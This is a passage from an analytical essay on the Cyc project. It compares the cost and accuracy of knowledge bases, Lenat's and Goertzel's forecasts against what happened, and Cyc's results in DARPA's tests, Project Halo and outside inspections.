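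The original paper, *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), put the number of correct triples at 33 million, about a third of the total. Each correct triple cost a hundredth of a cent, about 80 times less than in YAGO, the cheapest of the automatic projects in Paulheim's survey, and at least 20,000 times less than in the manual projects. This figure covers only the use of the model. Like the figure for DBpedia, it leaves out the cost of producing the source, in this case the training of GPT-4o-mini.

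*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with a stronger model, GPT-4.1, and collected 100 million triples for $14,000. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) found that the resulting knowledge base was significantly less accurate than earlier benchmarks had indicated, and that inconsistency, ambiguity and invented facts remained major problems. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) addresses the ambiguity by distinguishing entities that share a name, and lets users inspect how it made each distinction.

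The next table shows these results alongside the older ones. The accuracy figures come from different tests, and some are for an earlier version than the one priced.

| Knowledge base | Main source | Cost per statement | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | paid staff | $5.71 | no systematic figure published |
| Freebase | volunteers | $2.25 | not given |
| NELL | web pages | 14.25 cents | 74% in 2010 |
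| DBpedia | Wikipedia | 1.85 cents | not given |
| YAGO | Wikipedia and a dictionary | 0.83 cents | over 95% |
| GPTKB, first run | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0035 cents (0.01 per correct triple) | about 33% |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 0.014 cents | below earlier benchmarks |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 are well behind the models of late 2026, so their error rates should not be taken as a limit on the method. But the GPTKB team doubted that larger models alone would be enough. A larger model can give correct facts about more obscure subjects, but it may then produce made-up facts about even more obscure ones. One remedy is to ask a model only about subjects on which its answers are reliable. *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* found even GPT-4 too inaccurate without such selection, but estimated that GPT models could add 27 million high-accuracy statements across 41 common relations.

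### What a cheap triple leaves out

A list in which a third of the entries are correct is worth much less than the correct entries alone, because someone has to find them. At one minute per triple, checking GPTKB's first 101 million triples by hand would take about 840 person-years and cost $84 million at Cyc's usual rate, or roughly $2.55 for each correct triple. That would bring the cost back into the range Paulheim found for manual work. A second model could check the triples for far less money, as one did for West and colleagues, but its own mistakes would remain in the result.

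Errors also do more damage when a program reasons from its knowledge than when it looks up single facts. If a conclusion depends on five statements with independent errors, and each statement is 99 percent reliable, all five are correct 95 percent of the time. This drops to 77 percent if each statement is 95 percent reliable, and to less than half of one percent if each is 33 percent reliable. Cyc was built for long chains of reasoning, which is a good argument for having its staff check every assertion by hand, but the argument is weaker because Cycorp has not published how accurate the checked assertions were.

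GPTKB and Cyc also differ in content. GPTKB might record Vannevar Bush's birthplace, a fact Lenat was content to leave to a database. A typical Cyc rule applies to any number of people, including those nobody has entered into Cyc, and can contain conditions and exceptions that don't fit in a single triple. But many of Cyc's assertions only place one concept under another, and these could be written as triples. A uniform figure of $5.71 per assertion therefore greatly overstates the cost of the simple ones and understates the cost of the difficult ones.

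The strongest defence of Cyc's cost may be that new projects can reuse knowledge already paid for. Lenat said in 2019 that the Cleveland Clinic project needed about 120,000 new assertions, half a percent of the knowledge base, and that 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions already existed. At $5.71 each, the new assertions would have cost about $685,000. These figures come from Cycorp, however, and a system built only for heart surgery might have needed less knowledge.

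By 2025, a program could collect a hundred million triples for less than the price of a used car. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), written by a group of 32 that includes former Cyc staff, says that the goal of a comprehensive, multi-purpose knowledge resource, reminiscent of Cyc, persists in the field.

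## Forecasts compared with what happened

Lenat and Goertzel both predicted what their systems would achieve by certain dates, most of which have passed. A dated forecast commits its author in advance to some idea of success, whereas people can reinterpret a project's size or cost afterwards. The table lists the main forecasts and two statements, from 2015 and 2016, in which Lenat described Cyc as nearly or essentially finished.

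| Made | Forecast or statement | Due | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Cyc will contain a one-volume encyclopedia | 1993 | The team changed its approach | Lenat, project plan |
| 1989 | Nobody will consider owning a computer without Cyc | about 2000 | Did not happen | Lenat and Guha, book |
| 1990 | The project might conclude | 1995 | It continued as a company | Lenat, midterm report |
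| 1991 | Cyc will reach the break-even point | 1994 or 1995 | Did not happen | Lenat, magazine interview |
| 1995 | "Very high" hopes for reading and machine learning | 2005 | Staff still entered knowledge by hand | Lenat, progress report |
| 1997–98 | A "generally intelligent artifact" will exist | 2020 or 2025 | Cyc had not become one | Lenat, in magazine reports |
| 2001 | The public will enter 10 million assertions | 2002 | Cyc's total was about 1.5 million | Lenat, magazine interview |
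| 2001 | Cyc will hold 100 million assertions | 2007 | About 30 million in 2022 | same interview |
| 2001 | Cyc will know all that humanity knows | 2011 | Did not happen | same interview |
| 2005 | Cyc may underlie countless programs, but this could easily take two decades | 2025 or later | Had not happened by 2025 | Lenat, magazine interview |
| 2006 | Goertzel: the Singularity in ten years, "if we really, really try" | 2016 | Did not happen | conference talk |
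| 2015 | The groundwork is 95 percent complete | none | No outside test exists | Lenat, talk |
| 2016 | Cyc is essentially done | none | No outside test exists | MIT Technology Review |
| 2024 | Goertzel: human-level AI is plausible in three to eight years | 2027–2032 | Not yet due | conference talk |

The most accurate forecast so far is Lenat's pessimistic one from 2005, in which he suggested how long the work might take instead of setting a deadline. His other forecasts were too optimistic, though some were more cautious than they seem in a short summary.

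### What Lenat committed himself to

Under the 1985 schedule, a small expert team would first encode 400 encyclopedia articles, as different from each other as possible. From 1988 to 1993, between 10 and 50 lightly trained staff would add the remaining 30,000 or so by copying and editing the encodings of similar articles. Most articles were one paragraph long, and Lenat and his co-authors allowed one paragraph per person per day. They put the total at about 150 person-years, or 30 people working for five years.

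The Cyc team also warned that it might fail in some ways, for instance because its ideas about reasoning by analogy might not work on a large scale. The team later concentrated on the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out, so the missed date of 1993 is weak evidence about how fast it worked.

In the 1990 midterm report, Lenat and Guha promised to argue how and why the project "might conclude" within another five years. That wording makes it hard to call the forecast wrong. Lenat was more definite a year later, when he told Scientific American that Cyc would reach the break-even point for learning by reading in 1994 or 1995.

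The 1995 forecast was also worded as a hope. Lenat wrote that, as Cyc approached completion, his team had very high hopes for language understanding and machine learning in the next ten years. But the same article describes an older, firmer plan, in which the million axioms Cyc held by 1995 would let it start collecting knowledge in those two ways from the mid-1990s. Lenat wrote only that the project was moving toward this transition, so the expected date had slipped by up to ten years.

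He recalled in the same article that he had been less confident in 1984, when he and Mary Shepherd began the work knowing they had little chance of success but seeing no alternative to trying.

The article also predicted that within a decade Cyc could help a word processor notice when an author had promised to address something later and never did. Language models can now do this. Lenat was right that computers would eventually check a text's content as well as its spelling, but it took longer than he predicted and came from a method he had rejected.

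The boldest forecasts came in 2001, when Lenat told the journalist Clive Thompson that the public would soon teach Cyc over the internet, entering 10 million assertions in 2002 and more each year after that. He predicted that Cyc would know as much as a typical person by 2007. By 2011, through reading and talking with people, it would have learned everything humanity knew, and from then on it could learn more only by running its own experiments.

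### What an outsider can check

Anyone with a reliable count can check the forecast of 100 million assertions by 2007, because it gives a number and a date. Cyc's published total for 2017, ten years after the deadline, was 24.5 million. Lenat wrote that year in a column for Cognitive World, an online magazine, that Cyc knew only 15 million things. Both figures are less than a quarter of the target, so the forecast failed whichever is right. If the totals had been close to the target, outsiders would have had to inspect the knowledge base to settle the question.

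The 2015 statement is much harder to test. Lenat, who called the first stage of his plan priming the pump, said in a talk that year that the pump was 95 percent primed. At the time he put Cyc's size at 15 million assertions. If priming depended only on the number of assertions, the remaining 5 percent would have taken fewer than a million more:

```
15 million / 0.95   = 15.8 million
24.5 million / 0.95 = 25.8 million
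```

The second line uses the higher count from 2017, in case 15 million was too low. Cyc had about 30 million assertions by 2022, more than either result, yet its staff were still checking every new assertion by hand. Most of the later assertions may have been specialist ones that did nothing to prime the pump, but nobody outside Cycorp can tell, because the company has not published a definition of "primed" or a test for it.

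The percentage is also hard to reconcile with Lenat's earlier estimates. On the scale he and Guha used around 1990, 15 million assertions would be 1.5 percent of common sense, and Cyc would need at least 10 percent to learn mostly on its own. The change of language and the more general rules that came with it could explain part of this gap, which is at least sixfold, but probably not all of it.

When Lenat spoke to MIT Technology Review in 2016 of "the doneness of Cyc", he meant only the entry of general common sense by hand. This was the first stage of his plan and did not include specialist knowledge. In a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said his team was "about at the end of that process". The same milestone was therefore described as 95 percent complete in 2015, essentially complete in 2016 and nearly complete in 2021. These descriptions can't be used to measure progress,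 though they may all be reasonable in casual speech.

### Whether more money would have helped

The founders of Cyc wrote in 1985 that they could attempt a project of this scale only with funding for a decade-long effort, and the MCC consortium provided it. By 1995 the team had put in about 100 person-years, two thirds of the labour in the original estimate, so a shortage of staff may have slowed the early work somewhat.

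The 2001 forecast depended more on volunteers than on money. Lenat expected thousands or even millions of people to teach Cyc, but far fewer did, perhaps partly because Cycorp gave them so little to work with. The first version of OpenCyc was tiny, and the company planned to keep the public version at least two years behind the full system. Even Open Mind Common Sense, which did attract volunteers, collected far fewer than 10 million statements.

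Lenat told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the early estimates for Cyc, about a million pieces of knowledge or one or two person-centuries of work, had been too low by a factor of ten. He did not blame a lack of money, saying that Cyc's funding had grown too and had paid for a couple of person-millennia of work.

More money each year could still have sped up the first stage. In principle, 500 people could have done 2,000 person-years of work in four years instead of four decades, although keeping their entries consistent would have been difficult. Lack of money could therefore reasonably explain why Lenat called the hand-coding essentially done in 2016 instead of 1995.

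A lack of funding is a poor explanation for why Cyc fell short of its forecasts. In his 1995 article, Lenat wrote that resolving an ambiguous sentence goes from impossible to trivial once the reader has the relevant common sense. If so, reading should have become much easier once Cyc had that knowledge, without another large investment. Even if only half of the funding served the original goal, as Lenat once suggested, that half still paid for about 1,000 person-years of work, several times what the founders had planned.

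### What a missed forecast shows

Cyc's failure to reach the break-even point by 1995 was not a strong reason to abandon it. A single missed deadline mostly shows that somebody underestimated the work, and large software projects often run late and still succeed.

Repeated missed forecasts are more informative. In 1991 Lenat thought Cyc was three or four years from learning mainly by reading. In 1995 he hoped for major progress on this within ten years, and in 2001 he expected Cyc to have read everything within another ten. The estimated time remaining should shrink as a project approaches its goal. Lenat's estimate grew, which suggests that the team was discovering new difficulties at least as fast as it was solving old ones.

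Lenat's theory predicted that Cyc would start learning mainly by reading once its stock of common sense was complete. The most serious evidence against the theory is that, by his own account, the stock was more or less complete between 2016 and 2021, but Cyc did not start learning this way. Either the knowledge was much less complete than he thought, or it was not enough. If it was less complete, his theory could still be right, but the project's own leader would have been unable to tell how far along it was.

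### Goertzel's forecasts

In his best-known forecast, Goertzel argued at a 2006 conference in Helsinki that the Singularity could be ten years away "if we really, really try". The Singularity is a hypothetical period of extremely rapid change that would follow the creation of machines more intelligent than people. He used nearly the same phrase as the title of an essay collection in 2014.

The phrase doesn't specify how many people or how much money would count as really trying. When 2016 passed without a Singularity, Goertzel could fairly say that the world had not really tried. That excuse is more plausible for OpenCog than for Cyc, since OpenCog had far less money. But it would work equally well for any design, even one that could never succeed, so the missed date is weak evidence about whether OpenCog's approach is sound.

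In early 2024 Goertzel said that human-level AI could plausibly arrive within three to eight years, or between 2027 and 2032. The date range makes this forecast easier to check, provided people agree on what counts as human level. But the forecast did not require OpenCog to be the system that got there, so if language models reached human level in 2028, Goertzel would be right about the date without that supporting OpenCog's design.

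Goertzel has continued to promote that design. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel (2025) presented the project's latest version as a practical path to general intelligence and then superintelligence. Testing that description would require knowing which results should appear along the way, and when.

### How forecasts about neural networks fared

Early enthusiasts for neural networks made equally bad forecasts. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. A first version that could read and write was supposed to take about a year and cost $100,000. The machine Rosenblatt's team built learned to tell simple images apart.

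Later experts also made mistaken forecasts. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later, radiologists were still reading scans and hospitals were still training new radiologists.

Since about 2020, many forecasts have instead underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by mid-2022. They expected about 13 percent, and the actual score was 50 percent. Around the same time, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave AI an 8 percent chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in 2025. This result fits the pattern,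 though a single surprise doesn't prove that 8 percent was a bad estimate.

Critics of machine learning were wrong too. Lenat wrote in 1995 that existing methods of language understanding and machine learning would probably never scale up. In MIT Technology Review's 2016 article, the psychologist Gary Marcus described deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, as "mainly about perception". That fairly described its main successes at the time, but within a few years the same basic method was producing essays and computer programs.

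People remember forecasts that went badly wrong, so these examples are not a random sample and don't show that neural network researchers predict better than Lenat did. Progress in neural networks has sometimes been slower than experts expected and sometimes much faster, while Cyc never reached a major goal ahead of schedule. The forecasts about MATH and the Olympiad were also easy to score, because outsiders had written the problems and anyone could compare the result with the prediction.

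### What a good milestone would contain

In their first plan for Cyc, Lenat and his co-authors came close to setting good milestones. They listed eight goals, and for each they gave a measure of success and explained what they would do if they failed. One goal was for staff to find and enter knowledge faster with Cyc's new graphical interface than with a text editor. If they could not, the team would try other displays or improve the text editors. Another goal was to encode an example of each of the 400 kinds of encyclopedia article, using about 10,000 frames. If that was still out of reach after a few years, they wrote, it would be time to rethink the entire project.

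The last of the eight goals was weaker as a test of progress. Connecting Cyc to other AI programs was supposed to improve those programs' performance, but if it didn't, the founders thought they might have to wait until Cyc was closer to its final size. Since the estimate of that size kept changing, they could have given that answer for decades.

A good milestone needs a date, a budget and a result that outsiders can measure. If the money does not arrive, the forecast is void and nobody has to argue about excuses later. The project should also state in advance what it would conclude from a failure. In 1995 Lenat could have written something like this:

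> By the end of 2005, with a staff of 50, Cyc will read 100 newspaper articles chosen by an independent judge. It will record at least 90 percent of the facts in them correctly, and its staff will spend less time helping it than they would need to enter the same facts by hand. If it fails, we will conclude that a million axioms are not enough, and we will publish the errors so that others can see whether missing knowledge caused them.

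This would have tested the break-even point directly. Cyc might well have failed, but a list of its errors would still have been useful. If most of them had come from missing common sense, Lenat would have had good evidence for continuing to add it. If Cyc had the necessary knowledge and still misread the sentences, the team would have known by 2005 that Cyc needed a better way of reading.

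## Controlled tests of Cyc

Cycorp never committed to a reading test like that one, but two sponsors tested Cyc on other tasks in the late 1990s and early 2000s. These tests had a fixed design, rival systems and independent graders, which demonstrations for visitors lacked.

### Questions about a crisis in the Gulf

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the $34 million High Performance Knowledge Bases programme from 1997 to 1999 to find out whether developers could build very large knowledge bases quickly by reusing existing ones. Two teams built rival systems for the main test. The software company Teknowledge led one, which included Cycorp and used all of Cyc. The defence contractor SAIC led the other, which combined tools and smaller knowledge bases from Stanford University, the research institute SRI International and several others. SAIC's team also had an ontology of about 3,000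 of Cyc's most general terms.

The systems had to answer questions that an intelligence analyst might ask during a crisis. In the invented scenario, fighting between Saudi Arabia and Iran led to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. One question was what risks Iran would face if it closed the strait. A good answer was that other countries might impose economic sanctions, because the closure would violate an international norm on freedom of the seas. The systems also had to explain each answer and cite a source. The teams knew the questions only as templates, with blanks for details such as countries and actions. There were billions of ways to fill in the blanks, so nobody could prepare the answers one by one.

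In the June 1998 test, the teams ran their systems on sample questions they had been able to study for months, then on about 110 new ones. They had four days to improve their systems before retrying the same questions and attempting a similar batch for the first time. The organisers then changed the scenario and repeated the cycle. Experts graded more than 1,500 answers by hand, giving each 0 to 3 points for correctness, explanation, sources and the way the system had represented the question.

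Scores rose between each test and retest, and they were about as high on the new batch of similar questions. The teams had therefore added knowledge of some general use, rather than just correcting individual answers. Teknowledge's system answered more questions than SAIC's in every batch and did better overall. Before the scenario changed, both systems gave perfect answers to about 60 to 70 percent of the questions they attempted. After the change, Teknowledge's system also led on this measure, by about 10 percentage points.

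This is Cyc's best result in any of the tests, and the timing of the lead fits Lenat's theory, since broad knowledge should help most when the situation changes. But the lead could also have come from the larger amount of new material, or from software that worked together more smoothly, rather than from Cyc's common sense. The Teknowledge team added some 80,000 assertions to Cyc for the first year's test, some of them automatically. The merged knowledge base that SAIC's team had at the end of that year contained about 21,000, not counting many individual facts. Cyc also had 14 years of work behind it, while SAIC's team had to connect tools from many institutions.

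### Planning around a bombed bridge

Another test in the programme required much more specialised knowledge. Each system was given a destroyed bridge or a blocked tunnel and had to work out how enemy engineers could repair or bypass it, how long that would take, and what equipment they would need. The graders compared each plan with those of human experts.

Teknowledge and the University of Edinburgh each built a planner inside Cyc. The University of Southern California and George Mason University used other software, although Southern California's system included some general concepts from Cyc. Southern California's system attempted every problem, while George Mason's attempted fewer and made fewer mistakes. The evaluators judged both to be at expert level. Edinburgh's planner covered the fewest problems but did well on those. Teknowledge's planner covered somewhat more, with uneven results.

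Cyc's general knowledge saved Teknowledge some work. The team needed only one new rule to state that using a device requires having control over it, because Cyc already grouped clearing rubble, clearing mines and cutting into a river bank under a single kind of action. But nobody had used Cyc for planning before, so the team had to build the planner as well as supply it with knowledge. Kingston, in *High Performance Knowledge Bases*, treats the four systems as different approaches to acquiring knowledge, representing it and reasoning with it. Because the systems differed in so many ways, their ranking can't isolate the value of Cyc's knowledge.

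A third test, on interpreting the movements of military vehicles, is not useful evidence about Cyc because Teknowledge ran out of time to fully integrate the analysis programs.

### Measuring reuse

In *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?*, Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues (1999) studied how much existing knowledge the teams reused in the programme's first year. If a task needs *n* terms or assertions and *k* of them already exist in an earlier knowledge base, the reuse rate is *k*/*n*. They found that some kinds of existing knowledge helped more than others and that several factors affected how much of it people used.

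For example, SRI's staff had to represent the question of whether Iran had launched ballistic missiles in wartime since the fall of the Shah. The ontology derived from Cyc already had terms for who performs an action, what device they use, when a period starts, and whether one time is later than another. SRI added terms for ballistic missiles, attacks and Iran after the Shah. Four of the seven terms came from the ontology, a reuse rate of 57 percent.

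Over the whole knowledge base, the rate was much lower. Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues (2000), in *Ontology Construction Tool Kit*, SRI's final report on its part of the programme, put it at about 15 percent. The rate depended heavily on which earlier knowledge base they used for comparison. It was about 35 percent when they compared the final version with their own first-year work, and about 80 percent when they compared it with the version that existed just before the last tests. (The accompanying table gives lower overall rates for these two comparisons, 21 and 62 percent.)

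A rate of 15 percent is respectable for an ontology not designed for this task. The ontology contained every term SRI needed to represent time and paths, such as the route of a pipeline. But it included only terms and their classification, not Cyc's rules about the everyday world, so the rate does not measure how useful those rules would have been.

The rate also counts items instead of hours. Designing the most general concepts is the hardest part of building an ontology, so reusing 15 percent of the items might save more than 15 percent of the work. But reuse also takes work. *Using Prior Knowledge* (Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues, 2000) describes how SRI had to translate the ontology into another language, learn how its builders had organised it, select the relevant part, and change some of it to suit a different inference engine. When the SAIC team merged its knowledge bases, staff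 from SRI and Stanford had to meet to settle on one way to represent support for a terrorist attack, because their representations were incompatible. To find out whether reuse saved time overall, a second team would have had to build the same knowledge base from scratch.

### The Cleveland Clinic claim

Lenat claimed that 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used in its patient searches for the Cleveland Clinic already existed, which is also a reuse rate. For comparison, the rate in SRI's table is 71 percent for the material its system used to answer test questions, if everything present just before the tests counts as old.

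To interpret the 95 percent, an outsider would first need to know how Cycorp counted. Suppose Cyc answered 100 questions, and each answer used the same 19 general assertions plus one new medical assertion of its own:

```
Counting every use:            1,900 old / 2,000 total = 95%
Counting each assertion once:     19 old /   119 total = 16%
```

Both percentages would be correct. The first would still be impressive if the 19 assertions expressed common sense that was hard to write down, but much less so if they were basic classification rules that any knowledge base has, or medical knowledge that Cycorp had added for an earlier customer.

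Confirming the claim would require a log of the clinic's questions, listing the assertions behind each answer and the date each assertion was entered. Cycorp could then remove the older common-sense assertions and record which answers Cyc no longer found. The clinic would also have to check the answers against patient records and compare them with those of a simpler system that had only a standard medical vocabulary. If the simpler system found the same patients, the old assertions would have been unnecessary, even though Cyc had used them.

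### Experts who enter their own knowledge

DARPA's next programme, Rapid Knowledge Formation, aimed to ease the knowledge acquisition bottleneck by letting subject experts enter what they knew directly, with little or no help from people trained in logic. In one evaluation, experts entered knowledge from about ten pages of a biology textbook, and the systems then answered test questions. The questions did not come from an established examination, so the scores are hard to compare with human performance.

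Writing rules was the hardest part. *Rule Induction for Knowledge Acquisition in RKF* reports that in the second year's test, the experts who used KRAKEN, Cycorp's tool for the programme, entered only about five to seven rules each. Specialists had entered simple facts for the Terrorism Knowledge Base far faster, so the experts probably struggled more with the logic of rules than with the software.

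*Rule Induction* proposed that the experts describe examples, which is easier, and let a program work out the rules. This was sensible, but it used machine learning for the step Lenat had expected people to do by hand.

### A chemistry examination

Project Halo was the most thorough of the tests. Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions across the sciences and explain its answers. In 2002 Vulcan began a six-month pilot to find out how close existing systems were to that goal. The three competitors were Cycorp, the German company Ontoprise, and a team led by SRI with Boeing and the University of Texas.

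Each team had four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. Vulcan then locked the systems on its own servers and released 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement (AP) examination, which American school students take for university credit. The teams spent two weeks translating the questions into their own formal languages, so the systems did not have to read English. A committee checked that the translations did not add information or leave out a difficulty. Three chemistry professors then graded 168 answers and parts of answers, awarding up to one point for correctness and up to one for the explanation.

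| | Cycorp | Ontoprise | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | parts of Cyc | from scratch | a small library of general concepts |
| Multiple choice (50 points) | just over 50% | about 70% | about 70% |
| Detailed answers (80 points) | slightly ahead | close behind | close behind |
| Free-form answers (38 points) | behind SRI | behind SRI | clearly ahead |
| Running time in the examination | over 12 hours | 2 hours | 5 hours |
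| Running time after later changes | 27 hours | 9 minutes | 30 minutes |

Overall, SRI finished slightly ahead of Ontoprise, which finished slightly ahead of Cycorp. Most of the graders gave every system more than 40 percent for correctness. Vulcan considered this comparable to a 3 on the AP scale of 1 to 5, close to the human average of 2.82. The result was much better than Vulcan had expected, although the systems had covered only 70 pages and people had translated the questions for them.

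Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than either of the others, but the organisers and teams, including Cycorp's own staff, reported no measurable advantage from the extra knowledge. Ontoprise did slightly better than Cycorp with 41 chemical concepts and 345 rules and other assertions. Vulcan had written the free-form section partly so that common-sense knowledge could help, with questions such as why tap water conducts electricity well when pure water does not. Vulcan was surprised that Cycorp did not do better there.

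Cyc's defenders have some good replies to its low score on the chemistry test. Cycorp used only part of Cyc, the 6,000 concepts in OpenCyc and 8,000 more from the full system, along with 1,000 new concepts. Many of the 8,000 were included to produce English explanations. Cyc also lost points because of how it handled multiple-choice questions. When it could not prove one of the answers, it tried to rule out the others, and sometimes it returned several letters, which earned nothing. If this explains the whole gap in the multiple-choice section, it lowered Cycorp's overall score by five or six percentage points, which might have been enough to catch the other entrants. Chemistry problems are also a poor test of common sense, since a student can solve most of them using only what is in the textbook.

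The graders complained most about Cyc's explanations. They rarely found mistakes in them, but some were more than 16 pages long and buried the important chemistry among trivial steps. Cyc could put any step of its reasoning into English automatically, which Lenat considered a decisive advantage over machine learning. The other teams had instead written templates for the steps that mattered.

### Why the systems lost points

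The teams tried to find the cause of every lost point. Many mistakes came from missing or badly represented chemistry knowledge. SRI had four chemists summarise the textbook first, whereas Cycorp and Ontoprise relied on specialists in knowledge representation. Cycorp and Ontoprise said afterwards that they would use chemists if they did it again.

In other cases the systems had the relevant knowledge but no method for using it. All three failed when asked for the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 placed in front of the formula. They had information about both uses of the number, but no procedure for comparing them. They also failed a question that asks the student to explain what went wrong when the usual calculation gives an acid a pH above 7, which is impossible for an acid in water. Adding more facts about chemistry would not have solved either problem, because the systems needed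 to reason about their own knowledge and methods.

Vulcan estimated the cost at about $10,000 per page for each team, or $700,000 for the 70 pages. At that price, a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million, and Vulcan concluded that the cost had to fall substantially before a Digital Aristotle was practical. Because Ontoprise started from nothing and had similar costs, the test provides no evidence that Cyc's existing knowledge made new knowledge cheaper to add.

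### Speed

After the teams had improved their systems, Cycorp's took 180 times as long as Ontoprise's to process the Halo examination. The size of its knowledge base explained some of the difference. A large store of common sense slows the inference engine on every question, including those that don't need it, because the engine has more assertions to consider.

One remedy is to select a small set of relevant assertions before reasoning begins. Witbrock and Goolsbey (2016) instead worked on keeping every assertion available and using rules of thumb to decide which possibilities the engine tries first. This suits Cyc's purpose better, since common sense may be needed unexpectedly. Other researchers had used reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning by trial and error, to guide the search.

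The best-known finding about Cyc's speed is that switching off the general theorem prover made Cyc slightly faster. The prover had timed out on a million or more queries. If those queries were typical, it would have solved fewer than about three in a million, which is strong evidence that it was useless within the time allowed and that Cycorp was right to drop it. But a system can also be fast because it gives up early. A proper measure of speed would be the percentage of a fixed set of questions that Cyc answered correctly within, say, ten seconds. Cycorp has not published a series of such results.

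### Reading English

Lenat's plan depended on Cyc learning to read, but there are only scattered figures for how well it did. In 1994 its software could parse about 75 percent of newspaper sentences. Parsing a sentence means working out its structure, which is only part of understanding it. A program could parse both of the sentences about police and protestors and still not know who "they" were. (Pairs like this later became a standard test of common sense, called Winograd schemas.)

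A figure from 2006 comes closer to measuring learning. People judged that about half of the sentences Cyc had extracted from text were correct. That accuracy was far too low for Cyc to add the sentences to its knowledge base on its own and reason from them.

Even with only one extracted sentence in two correct, the extraction might still have been accurate enough for Cyc to pass Lenat's break-even point with human help. A reviewer would have had to check two sentences, on average, to get one correct one. Adding an assertion by hand took 8 to 10 minutes on average over the whole project, so checking would have been faster if it took less than about four minutes per sentence. This assumes that the extracted sentences were as valuable as those written by hand, which is doubtful. Around this time, Cycorp had a program that used Cyc's existing knowledge to choose what to look up, found candidate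 facts through Google, and searched again to verify them. The program collected particular facts, not general rules.

### With and without common sense

Together, the tests measured how much knowledge teams could reuse, how quickly people could enter more, and how well the resulting systems answered questions in a field the teams had prepared for. None measured whether broad common sense improves performance on unfamiliar tasks, although that expected benefit was the main reason for building Cyc. The change of scenario in the 1998 test came closest, but both teams had several days to enter new knowledge before they saw the new questions, and both systems contained some of Cyc's general concepts.

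The easiest way to test how much Cyc's common-sense rules helped would have been to delete them and run the 1998 questions again. But this would have biased the result in Cyc's favour. The Teknowledge team had no reason to write its own versions of rules that Cyc already had, so deleting those rules would have left gaps that a team working without Cyc would have filled.

A fairer experiment would compare two copies of Cyc, one complete and one without its general rules about everyday life. The second copy would keep the classification of concepts, the inference engines and the language software. After Cycorp had frozen both copies, an outside body would choose five fields at random from a long list, perhaps including dairy farming, tenancy disputes and first aid. In each field, two equally experienced teams would draw lots for the copies, then get the same reading material and amount of time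 to add knowledge. Both copies would answer the same 80 questions per field before and after the teams added knowledge. The graders would not know which copy gave each answer.

That makes 400 questions for each copy, roughly enough to detect an improvement from 50 to 60 percent four times out of five. Answers within one field tend to be right or wrong together, so adding fields would help more than adding questions to each one. At Halo's price of $700,000 per team, the experiment would have cost about $7 million, a fifth of the budget for High Performance Knowledge Bases.

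If Lenat was right, the complete copy should have done better before anyone prepared it for the field, and its team should have needed less time to reach a given score. If the two copies had done equally well, he could still have argued that Cyc was too small for its common sense to have an effect. Repeating the experiment as Cyc grew would have tested that argument, because the gap between the copies should have widened.

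## What outsiders concluded

No published experiment has compared Cyc with and without its common-sense knowledge. Most judgements of the project have therefore come from people who inspected whatever they could get: a book, a demonstration, a partial copy or old web pages. Inspectors can notice things that a test score leaves out, such as whether the knowledge is well organised, but Cyc's builders controlled nearly all access to it.

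### A book and a visit

In 1993 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published reviews of Lenat and Guha's book on Cyc, along with their reply. Reviewers who had only the book could judge the design, but not how often the system answered correctly. In *Evaluating CYC*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2016) found the book hard to read and more concerned with architecture than with content. He added that nobody had published another extensive description of Cyc in the 25 years after it.

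Guha and Lenat wrote in their reply that the most promising short-term uses of Cyc were fairly mundane, such as smarter spreadsheets, directed marketing and easier access to several databases at once. This forecast was more accurate and much more modest than their others from those years.

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, questioned Cyc directly in a short session in 1994. He had prepared a long list of questions, some of which appear in a student paper by Stoffer (2000), *CYC: Building HAL*. One was how much Tom and Harry differ in height, given the differences between Tom and Dick and between Dick and Harry. Another was whether Tom could be taller than himself.

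Cyc did best on prepared material. For example, it could handle the sentence "A girl is on a white lounge chair". In *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a mailing-list message about Pratt's report, Hal Finney (2001) concluded that Cyc was good at combining facts and finding inconsistencies between databases, provided its concepts covered the subject. He thought this fit Cyc's good result in the Pentagon's 1998 test, where the teams had entered the relevant material beforehand.

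Cyc's knowledge was patchy outside prepared subjects. It included the fact that bread is food but not that bread isn't a drink. It also included the relative sizes of the planets but not the actual size of any of them, and the fact that the Earth has an atmosphere but not that the sky is blue.

Finney also wrote that Cyc's knowledge base included the facts that lack of food causes hunger and that people can die of starvation, but not that hunger and starvation are related. Pratt told Stanford Magazine that Cyc lacked the knowledge that people die without food. Both accounts could be right, because Cyc may have needed an assertion linking hunger to starvation before it could use the other two to conclude that people die without food.

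Pratt hardly used his list of questions, since most were clearly too hard for Cyc. According to Stoffer, Pratt ended his report by saying he had expected too much.

A short session like this can reveal surprising gaps but not how common they are. If Pratt had picked 100 questions at random and recorded the answers, a second visit ten years later would have shown how much Cyc had improved. By 2001 Finney could find no sign that the project had invited Pratt or anyone else back, and he thought this reflected badly on the project. The questions remained public, and around the beginning of 2023 somebody put them to ChatGPT. Programmers in a forum thread called *AI humor of the day* laughed at its answer that San Francisco is not west of New York.

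### Working with a partial copy

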